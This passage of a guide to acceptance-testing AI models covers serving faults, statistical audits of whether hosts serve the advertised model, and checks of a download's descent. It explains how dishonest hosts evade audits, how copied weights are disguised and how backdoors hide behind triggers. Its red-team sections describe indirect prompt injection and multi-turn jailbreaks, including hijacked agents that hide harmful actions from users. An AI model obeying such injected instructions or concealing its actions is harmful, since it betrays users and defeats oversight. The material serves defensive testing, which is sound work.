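| Context or output limit too low | The host or a settings file caps the length | The model misses facts from long documents, or hard questions get unfinished answers |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Calculations or working memory use too few bits, or number formats that don't fit together | Wrong tokens, or long answers that go astray |
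| Quantization loss | Rounding has changed the weights too much | Lower scores, sometimes only on long reasoning |
| Broken tool-call parsing | The software expects a slightly different format from the one the model writes | Tool calls disappear or show up as plain text |

Faults in the tokenizer, the template or the arithmetic can all produce garbled text. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), which sorts failures reported by users of open models, counts 94 cases of garbled text, more than any other kind of bad output. In another six cases, the model failed to enter its reasoning mode properly. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) traces 23% of the bugs it examined in serving software to configuration handling. In one of them, a model converted at 8-bit precision produced the wrong tokens when run on an engine set up for bfloat16.

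A missing system prompt can make a model look weak. *compar:IA* (2026), a French government website where people compare models, at first ran open-weight models without one. A model called Chocolatine performed comparably with the others only once it had its own system prompt.

### Kimi K2 and its tool calls

Moonshot's Kimi K2 is an open-weight model known for its tool calling. Outside hosts handled tool calls so unevenly that Moonshot published a test, the K2 Vendor Verifier. According to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the aim was to let customers choose a host by performance as well as cost and speed. Karvonen and colleagues note that some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the official service.

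EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a test that replays a fixed set of conversations, each with a list of available tools, on a host's copy of the model and compares the results with stored ones from the official model on Moonshot's API. It checks whether the copy calls a tool when the official model did, and whether the calls fit the schema. The first check is scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of the copy's calls made where the official model also made one) and recall (the share of the official model's calls that the copy also made).

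vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran this test on the published weights with vLLM. Only 218 tool calls succeeded, against nearly 1,300 on the official API, and there were three causes.

The largest fault was a missing marker in the prompt. Kimi's chat template has an option that adds this marker to open the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a template function names explicitly, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. vLLM therefore dropped the option without an error message, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The engineer found this by building the full prompt outside vLLM and sending it to a lower-level interface, which eliminated most of the failures.

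The second fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls that had no accompanying text. vLLM turned the empty text into a list, and the template pasted the programming notation for that list into the prompt. The third fault was an overly strict parser. Kimi's tool calls are supposed to have identifiers in a certain format. When the conversation history contained identifiers from another system, the model sometimes imitated them, and vLLM then discarded otherwise valid calls.

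After Moonshot corrected the template, a second run produced 1,007 successful calls and an F1 score of 84%. Another 318 calls still failed the schema check, partly because the model called tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that restricts the model to the names of available tools. The service also rewrites old identifiers before the model sees them. Some of the official service's reliability therefore came from software not included in the download. The invoicing company would have to build something similar or accept more failed calls.

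Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader test released with Kimi K2.6. Many odd benchmark results had come from wrong sampling settings, so the test first checks that the host enforces the right ones and doesn't continue until it does. A five-minute test of reading text in images then catches gross faults in image handling, and a second image test covers more varied pictures. The 2025 AIME problems, with answers of up to about 98,000 tokens, reveal memory faults and quantization damage that don't show up on short questions. The remaining tests cover tool calling and a long programming task. The whole run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

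Moonshot's API now fixes the temperature at 1.0 when the model reasons before answering, so testers can't record temperature-zero answers in that mode. They have to rely on repeated runs and scores instead.

### One model at many hosts

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran the 30 AIME problems 32 times at each of eleven hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 80% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so every request ran at medium effort instead of high. Microsoft updated the software, and within days Azure also scored 93.3%. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models and advertises that they keep their original accuracy.

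By August 2026, the differences appeared in other settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning. The most restrictive hosts scored half the reference score or less on the hard academic questions. For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. The lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b wrote about half as many tokens as the reference, so checking answer length is an easy way to catch such faults early.

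A combined score can hide such a fault. A host that scores 22% on tool calling, where the reference scores 37%, has kept 59% of the model's accuracy on that test. If it matches the reference on the other two tests, its overall index is still about 86%. The invoicing assistant depends on tool calls, so the company should check that result separately.

Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives figures for 15 hosts in late 2026. Ten were within 4 points of the reference. Google Vertex was at 78% and Together AI at 81%, more than a year after the model's release. Together AI had been among the six top hosts on the 2025 mathematics test. Its service may have changed since, but the earlier test also didn't include tools or long documents.

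### Faults that affect only some requests

A fault can also come and go. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem on its Claude models. A routing error related to context length, in its worst hour on August 31, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips corrupted the output of several models, for three days in some cases and about a week in another. For almost two weeks, a compiler bug interfered with Claude Haiku 3.5's choice of likely tokens.

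Karvonen and colleagues report that the symptoms included Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code. But the three faults overlapped and differed between kinds of hardware, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. A buyer who had tested the API in July would have seen none of the faults. For a rented model, running a small fixed set of prompts every day is a useful addition to the full acceptance test.

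Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three further faults in the spring of 2026, in the software around the models. One was a bug in how Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, deleted old reasoning. From March 26, it was supposed to do this once when a user returned after more than an hour, but it went on deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

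Code reviews, automated tests and staff use of the product all missed this bug, which appeared only after an hour of inactivity. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. A regression set of single questions would never catch a fault like this. The company would need saved conversations with many turns, including at least one with a long pause.

The other two changes were deliberate. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in March and reversed this in April after complaints. It also added an instruction to keep answers short, after weeks of testing had shown no regression. The instruction later lowered the score on one evaluation in a broader set by 3%, and Anthropic removed it. The weights were the same throughout, so a buyer should rerun the regression test after changing a system prompt or a default setting, as well as after changing the model.

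### What a matching score leaves untested

CAISI's reproduction of the GPQA-Diamond score was good evidence that its setup handled that kind of question properly, but it gave little information about other kinds of work. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on that test, close to the 91% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. The model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but the gap was about eight months on CAISI's own set. Both sets of scores can be accurate, but a buyer who had only reproduced the developer's figures would have expected too much of the model.

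GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions, so a slightly damaged copy could easily match the published figure.

A comparison can't reveal a fault that the reference shares. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's post on Hugging Face, lists places where the template shipped with gpt-oss-120b departs from OpenAI's description of the format, mostly in tool calling. If the company uses that template for both the reference and the candidate, the comparison will miss these errors. Checking the template against the written format avoids this. OpenAI also added a compatibility test to the model's code repository that checks, among other things, whether a host has implemented the tool-calling format correctly.

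The same limit applies to the weights. If the laboratory's original model reveals one firm's invoices to another when a customer words the request cleverly, a faithful copy will too, and it will still match the reference. A backdoored copy can also match the reference on every prompt that lacks the trigger, and some planted behavior appears only with a particular template, precision or type of hardware.

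## Checking that a model is the one it claims to be

Testers who run a regression test assume that they have the right model. But the invoicing company has only the uploader's tag as evidence of which model its candidate was derived from, and a company that rents a model knows only the name on the price list.

Testers checking a model's identity ask whether an API serves the model it advertises, whether a downloaded model descends from its stated base model, and what changed between that base and the download. An API advertised as serving an exact model should match it in every respect, so testers look for any difference. A fine-tune should differ from its base, so testers checking descent have to look for traits that further training leaves intact.

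A file hash (the checksum on the Oxford checklist) does little to confirm a model's identity, because a match with the official release rules out only tampering after release. Changing one weight changes the whole hash, so a legitimate quantized copy and a sabotaged one both fail to match. The invoicing company's candidate has no official hash, only the volunteers' own. A company that rents a model has no file to hash.

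### Model Equality Testing

For APIs, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a standard statistical one: do two sets of answers come from the same distribution? Their test has four steps:

1. Choose the prompts. The main experiments used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect an average of ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy and ten from the API, with the same settings.
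3. Measure how far apart the two sets are, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

The MMD depends on a kernel, a function k that scores how alike two answers to the same prompt are:

MMD = average k(two answers from the copy) + average k(two answers from the API) − 2 × average k(one answer from each)

Suppose each answer is a single word, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the API gives each word half the time. Two answers from the copy match 68% of the time, two from the API match 50% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the two distributions were the same, the three match rates would be equal and the MMD would be zero.

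Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues used a string kernel based on the Hamming distance. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

The tester can get a p-value by pooling all the answers, then shuffling the labels "copy" and "API" among them and recalculating the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If the API serves the same model, the labels are arbitrary and the real MMD should be typical of the shuffled values. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one, so eight such shuffles in 1,000 give a p-value of 0.8%.

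In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that makes a model's text recognizable). It always detected a swap to a different model, except for swaps within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as correct and still flagged 11 endpoints. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The figures are more than two years old and the services may have changed since, but later researchers still use the test as a baseline.

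### Sharper tests with the model's weights

A tester who can run the advertised model locally can also calculate how likely the API's answers are under that model. The rank-based uniformity test, from Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, takes one answer per prompt from the API and 100 from the local copy. At each position, the local copy ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made up entirely of top choices scores zero. The tester then finds where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones:

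r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so over n prompts the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread, with the values sorted from smallest to largest:

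ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Each prompt needs only one request and can come from ordinary conversations, so a host can't easily recognize the audit.

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent anything from none to all of their requests to a 4-bit copy, and averaged the rank test's power over that range. Average power was 0.64 for a Llama model, 0.59 for a Mistral model and 0.39 for a Gemma model. MMD tests with the same number of API requests averaged 0.63, 0.50 and 0.21. For 8-bit copies of the Mistral and Gemma models, the rank test averaged 0.05, the same as flagging at random with a 5% false-positive rate. A hidden system prompt that switched off the model's safeguards was much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

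The rank test is also less affected by small differences in formatting. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each Mistral answer, which moved every character by one position. The MMD test flagged the service in every trial. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in 21% of trials, close to the rank test's 19%.

DiFR, which the previous section described at temperature zero, also works at higher temperatures if the tester can fix the random seed. Common serving software draws a random number g for each token, multiplies it by the temperature T, adds the result to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the tester can repeat the draw and calculate:

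gap = (logit + T × g) for the tester's token − (logit + T × g) for the host's token

More than 98% of tokens typically match exactly, so a dishonest host can change little without being detected. Tests that measure only average likelihood are easier to evade. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its answers had the right average likelihood. A likelihood-based detector then performed barely better than chance, but DiFR still detected the model.

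The tester needs the weights, a host that accepts a seed, and knowledge of how the host's software draws tokens. Testing only at temperature zero removes the last two requirements, but a dishonest host could then serve the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures. In one variant, the host also sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations, which lets the tester detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. This variant requires the host's cooperation and doesn't check how the host chose the tokens.

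In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with the temperature-zero version. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three hosts' answers differed more. Two of those hosts, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference.

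### Auditing resellers of closed models

Outsiders can't download the weights of a closed model, so they have to use the developer's own API as the trusted reference. Relays, which resell access to other companies' models, often at a discount, are the services usually suspected of serving a different model from the one they claim.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models have strong and different habits in such choices. The audit sends five prompts 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the official API. A chi-squared test gives one p-value per prompt, and these are combined as follows:

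T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.1% and the other four give 50%, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.5%. One prompt with a very low p-value is therefore enough to make the combined p-value low, even if the others show no evidence of a difference.

Miao and colleagues tested the audit on all 240 possible swaps among 16 current models. For the four models whose costs they calculated, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Each swap replaced the whole model, which is usually easier to detect than quantization. Changing the settings could make the audit flag the correct model.

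Hidden system prompts cause the same problem for other text-based tests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*AgentProv*, 2026) added three system messages to five small models without changing the weights. Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model in ten of the 15 comparisons, and the rank test did so in eight. A system message consisting of a single space produced this error in Model Equality Testing for three of the five models.

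Their own test instead offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it calls. It gave one false alarm in the 15 comparisons and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. It flagged two of nine endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter, while Model Equality Testing flagged eight and the rank test seven. Nobody outside the hosting companies knows which verdicts were right.

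Whether such a flag is a false alarm depends on what the host promised. A hidden instruction doesn't change the model's identity, but a customer who paid for the model without one may well object. Token counts offer a simple clue that an instruction has been added, since most APIs report how many input tokens they processed. Five of the nine OpenRouter endpoints reported more tokens than the testers had sent.

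| Test | Requests to the API | Trusted reference | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 250 | Local copy or official API | None |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | Local copy | None |
| DiFR with a fixed seed | Enough for 300 to 5,000 tokens of output | Local copy | Seed and sampling method |
| Short-list choices | 250 | Official API or local copy | None |
| Tool choices | 1,000 | Official API or local copy | An API that supports tools |

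### What recent audits found

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial services that resell models in regions where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three services. They used LLMmap, a program that sends a few chosen prompts and finds the closest match in a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

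In a controlled trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the claimed model and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged about 5% and missed about 19%. Error rates that low can't explain 11 mismatches in 24. Any single match could still be wrong, especially if the real model isn't in the library.

The most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Wu, Zhao and colleagues chose questions that the official models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, and asked each question five times. They flagged seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price and two of the ten that didn't, a difference that is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). At one cheap relay, "Opus 5" got 70% of the answers right, compared with 99% at the official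 API, and the gap was similar when they retested.

Other results were less stable. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. Some relays may have changed what they served, but some of the differences may be noise, so one audit is weak grounds for accusing or trusting a relay. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. The researchers could not tell whether these relays had added hidden text or inflated the count.

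### How a dishonest host can pass

A host can try to evade an audit by sending only some requests, chosen at random, to the cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this among the ways to evade an audit, along with recognizing benchmark questions. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of its smaller relative GPT-6 Luna was flagged only 4% of the time, while replacing half was flagged 78% of the time. Replacing a quarter with answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, a less similar model, was always flagged. A host also passed the tool-choice test while serving GPT-5.4 mini instead of GPT-5.4 for 60% of requests.

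A host that recognizes the test and answers it with the genuine model is a more serious threat. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that such a host can defeat any fixed set of public questions, and that keeping the questions secret only delays the problem, because the host sees each one as it arrives. A customer's best defense is to test with prompts that look like its own traffic, because the host would then have to serve the genuine model for much of the real traffic to pass reliably.

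A host could also train a cheap model to imitate the expensive one. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the tool choices of one with 7 billion. The smaller model passed the test on the 48 prompts used in training but failed on 12 new ones. Testers should therefore write new prompts for each audit, even if they keep the same method.

### Testing whether a download descends from its base

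The invoicing company needs a test of descent for its candidate, because an equality test can reject a model after only a little further training. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for one pass on a small set of programming examples, and their equality test could usually tell the trained model from the original, even on Wikipedia text. A test of descent relies on a fingerprint, a pattern in a model's behavior that survives further training. Zhu and colleagues note that an equality test needs the opposite, a pattern that further training changes.

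Some developers plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to answer a secret prompt with a fixed phrase. A fingerprint uses the same mechanism as a backdoor but has a harmless payload. If the candidate model answers the prompt with that phrase, it almost certainly descends from the developer's model. The check works only if the developer planted a fingerprint and will either share the prompt or run the test.

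Otherwise the company can look for natural habits by giving the same prompts to the candidate, the stated base and 19 other models of similar size, then measuring how close the candidate's responses are to each model's. If the stated base were no more closely related to the candidate than the others, it would be the closest match only one time in 20. The other models should include close relatives of the base, such as its previous version, or the test will identify only the model's family.

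The tool choices that Wang and colleagues recorded give some idea of how well this works. In seven of eight model families, the average distance to models outside the family was 1.8 to 3 times the average distance within it. The exception was Hermes, whose models were made by fine-tuning three different base models with the same recipe. Each Hermes model was closer to its own base than to the other Hermes models, so its tool choices depended more on the base than on the recipe.

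But the Hermes models were between 7 and 33 units from their bases, and their average distance to models outside the Hermes family was 23, so at least one was farther from its own base than that average. Training for long reasoning had an even larger effect, moving one Qwen3 model about 14 times as far from its four relatives as they were from one another. A poor match may therefore only mean that someone trained the model heavily, though a close match is still good evidence of descent.

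### Comparing the weights layer by layer

The company has both sets of weights, so it can compare them directly. It first checks that the number of layers, the size of each matrix and the vocabulary agree. Then, for each matrix W, it calculates:

relative change = ‖W(candidate) − W(base)‖ / ‖W(base)‖

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two matrices with the same ‖W‖ that came from separate training runs have almost no correlation, which gives a relative change of about √2, or 1.41. The relative change for a fine-tune is usually far smaller. With millions of entries in a matrix, a strong correlation can't be a coincidence, so it is much better evidence of descent than any behavioral test. It doesn't show which model came first, because the correlation would be the same if the "base" were the copy.

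Quantization also changes the weights. Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values. If those values span 2.5 standard deviations on either side of zero, neighboring values are a third of a standard deviation apart, and the typical rounding error is about a tenth of a standard deviation. The relative change is then about 0.1 and the correlation about 0.995. The shared origin is still obvious, but a light fine-tune may change the weights by much less than the rounding does, so the rounding hides it. If the volunteers uploaded a full-precision version, the company should compare that with the base. Otherwise, it can quantize the base in the same way and compare the two quantized copies.

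The pattern across layers helps to answer the third question, what changed:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Small changes in nearly every matrix | Full fine-tuning |
| Changes only in certain matrices, each of low rank | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
| Some layers match the base and others match another model | A merge that stacks layers from both |
| One or two changed matrices and no other differences | A direct weight edit, or very limited training |
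| Extra rows in the token tables | Added vocabulary |
| No correlation in any layer | A different model, or a disguised copy |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two much thinner matrices to each weight matrix it changes. The difference from the base therefore has low rank, meaning that a small number of independent directions account for all of it. If a merged model averages two fine-tunes of the same base, its difference from the base is a weighted sum of their differences from it. If the company can download both parents, it can solve for the averaging weights and check whether any of the difference remains unexplained.

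Someone can disguise a copied model by reordering the neurons inside a layer and making the matching change in the next weight matrix. The model's outputs stay the same, but an entry-by-entry comparison of the weights finds almost no correlation. The tester has to match up the neurons before comparing weights, or compare the models' behavior instead. A lack of correlation is therefore weaker evidence against copying than a strong correlation is for it.

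### What a difference or a match means

Every fine-tune differs from its base, so finding a difference doesn't show that a model is harmful. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on 500 ordinary instructions each, and also on 500 harmful question-and-answer examples. Their test detected both kinds of training within the first pass through the data. A company that rejected every model with a detectable difference would reject all fine-tunes, including the one it wants. Knowing which layers changed doesn't help much either, because nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether a change made the model better at invoicing or worse at refusing harmful requests. The company has to test those behaviors directly.

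An unexplained difference is more informative. If the volunteers describe a LoRA fine-tune on support conversations, but the token tables and every matrix have changed, the company should ask why before going further. If the model is served through an API, the company should ask the host about its precision, chat template and system prompt, since testing the text alone can't show which of them changed or whether the change was intentional.

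A match also applies only to the prompts tested. Zhang and colleagues found that all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model in LLMmap, and Model Equality Testing found no significant difference on mathematics problems. But on questions from a medical licensing exam, accuracy was 84% at the official API and about 37% at all three resellers. The cause is unknown. A customer with a medical product would have discovered the problem only by including medical questions in the test. A host can also pass the test and then switch models a week later.

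## Red-team passes: testing safeguards under deliberate attack

A model can match its label and its reference outputs and still help a customer commit fraud. Testers find out how easily by attacking it as a dishonest customer or an outsider would. In a red-team pass, they set the list of harms, the number of attempts and the deadline in advance so that the attacks fit into an acceptance test.

### Choosing the harms and the attacks

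Testers start by listing the harms that matter for the product. Public sets of harmful requests include plenty about weapons and little about invoices. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study by the networking company Cisco, recommend testing a model in its intended business use. The invoicing company's list might begin like this:

| Harm | Likely attacker | Test | What counts as a failure |
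|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing another firm's invoices | A customer | Single-turn and multi-turn | Any of the other firm's data appears in an answer |
| Helping to forge an invoice | A customer | Single-turn and multi-turn | The answer would be of real use to a forger |
| Changing the bank details for a payment | Whoever wrote the invoice | Hijacking | The assistant calls the payment tool with the attacker's account number |
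| Sending customer data to an outsider | Whoever wrote a document the assistant reads | Hijacking | The assistant sends the data or writes a script that would |

In a single-turn test, the attacker sends one message and the tester scores the reply. In a multi-turn test, the attacker sends a series of messages, adapting each one to the model's last reply. A hijacking test uses indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces this vulnerability to how agents (models that take actions through tools) receive input. The developer's instructions and the outside data arrive as one combined text, with no firm boundary between them.

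The invoicing assistant needs a hijacking test because strangers write many of the documents it reads, whereas a chatbot that reads no outside data and has no tools hardly needs one.

### Running, scoring and retesting

Testers should attack the model inside the product, with the real system prompt, the real tools and any filters the company plans to use. The tools should act on a copy of the system that contains invented customers and can't make payments.

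Testers also need to tailor attacks to the model. In tests first published in January 2025, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed new attacks on one group of tasks and measured them on another, so that the result would not depend on attacks fitted to particular tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one.

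For hijacking, a program can check whether the agent made the harmful tool call, which leaves little room for dispute. A person or a judge model has to grade plain-text answers. Testers should report each harm separately, because an average can hide the serious ones. In CAISI's tests, five malicious tasks had an average success rate of 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom.

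When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always succeed, so some attacks must have been much harder than others. The number of tries in the test should reflect how many a real attacker could make. Somebody who sends invoices to the company's customers can try again every week with almost no effort.

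After a fix, testers should rerun the attacks that worked and try new variations on them. They should also rerun ordinary tasks, since a stricter system prompt may make the assistant refuse honest customers. One failed attack is weak evidence that the fix worked. An attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row about one time in eight, even if the fix did nothing.

### Cisco's test of eight open-weight models

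Chang and colleagues compared the results of automated single-turn and multi-turn attacks. For the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 prompts from a private collection. For the multi-turn test, an attacking model pursued 96 harmful goals with five strategies, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. The researchers report 499 conversations "across all models", but 96 goals with five strategies each make 480, so this is probably the number per model.

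| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

The average success rate rose from 13% to 64%. The study describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures give ratios between 1.7 and 8.5.

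Cisco's explanation is that models fail to maintain their defenses over a long conversation, but an attacker who gets more replies also gets more chances. If each reply had an independent 13% chance of being harmful, seven replies would include at least one harmful one about 62% of the time. This is only a rough comparison, because replies in a conversation aren't independent and the two tests used different requests. Still, the figures alone can't confirm Cisco's explanation. Either way, a buyer who runs only single-turn tests will underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

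The models also rank differently on the two tests. Gemma was easier to break than Qwen with a single message but much harder to break over a conversation. Cisco attributes Gemma's resistance over a conversation to Google's attention to safety, but Gemma is also by far the smallest model in the group and may have been less able to produce what the attacker wanted.

Cisco sells AI security products and used one of them for the tests. It acknowledges that the study is meant partly to show the value of such products. It also warns that the study's judge may have made mistakes in both directions and that repeating the tests might give different results.

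### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

In September 2025, CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The US government presented the results as proof of American leadership, but gaps that large are unlikely to be noise.

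By July 2026, the results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. For the hijacking test, CAISI simulated an office with email, a calendar and documents, and combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, it used one set of scenarios to pick the most effective of 31 public attacks and another set to measure how well that attack worked, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

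CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, testing only one task and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the American closed models.

GLM-5.2 also refused most of a set of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But CAISI also gave it ten tasks, none with openly malicious wording, that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, and it never refused. A buyer who tested only malicious-sounding requests would have greatly overestimated its safeguards against hacking. The invoicing company should therefore also test harmful requests that sound routine, such as asking for "all our invoices" with another firm's account number.

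CAISI ran the closed models with their developers' extra filters switched on and the open-weight models without any, because a company that hosts an open-weight model gets no filters unless it adds them. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between the models as supplied, but it doesn't show which model would be safer behind the same filter. It also covers only prompt-based attacks, and anyone who has the weights can modify the model to remove its refusals.

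### A competition to hijack 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI laboratories. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

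Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the participant write one piece of the data the agent would read. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. For example, the agent might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked the agent's actions, and a judge model scored its final reply.

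Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini in all 37. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so more attempts would probably have found more working attacks.

The organizers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks that had originally worked on Opus succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had originally worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus. A company that wants to keep attacks for reuse should therefore look for ones developed against strong models. It should also test with the reasoning setting its product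 will use, since 30% of the saved attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers rarely have. But they had only one turn, while a real attacker may be able to adapt over several. Some of the study's authors worked at laboratories whose models were tested, although participants did not know which model they were attacking.

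A model's score on hard science questions poorly predicted how well it resisted hijacking (the score's correlation with the attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that buyers can use such comparisons to judge the risks of different models. The results age quickly, though. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

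### Why success rates are hard to compare

That study has three attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, all correct: 0.5% of attempts, 35% of scenarios and 2.5% of saved attacks. Results from different studies are even harder to compare. In July 2026, an index from the security company F5 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58 for resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection, far below a Qwen model's 81.13, while CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant to hijacking than the open-weight models CAISI tested. The two organizations used different attacks and comparison models, so both may be right.

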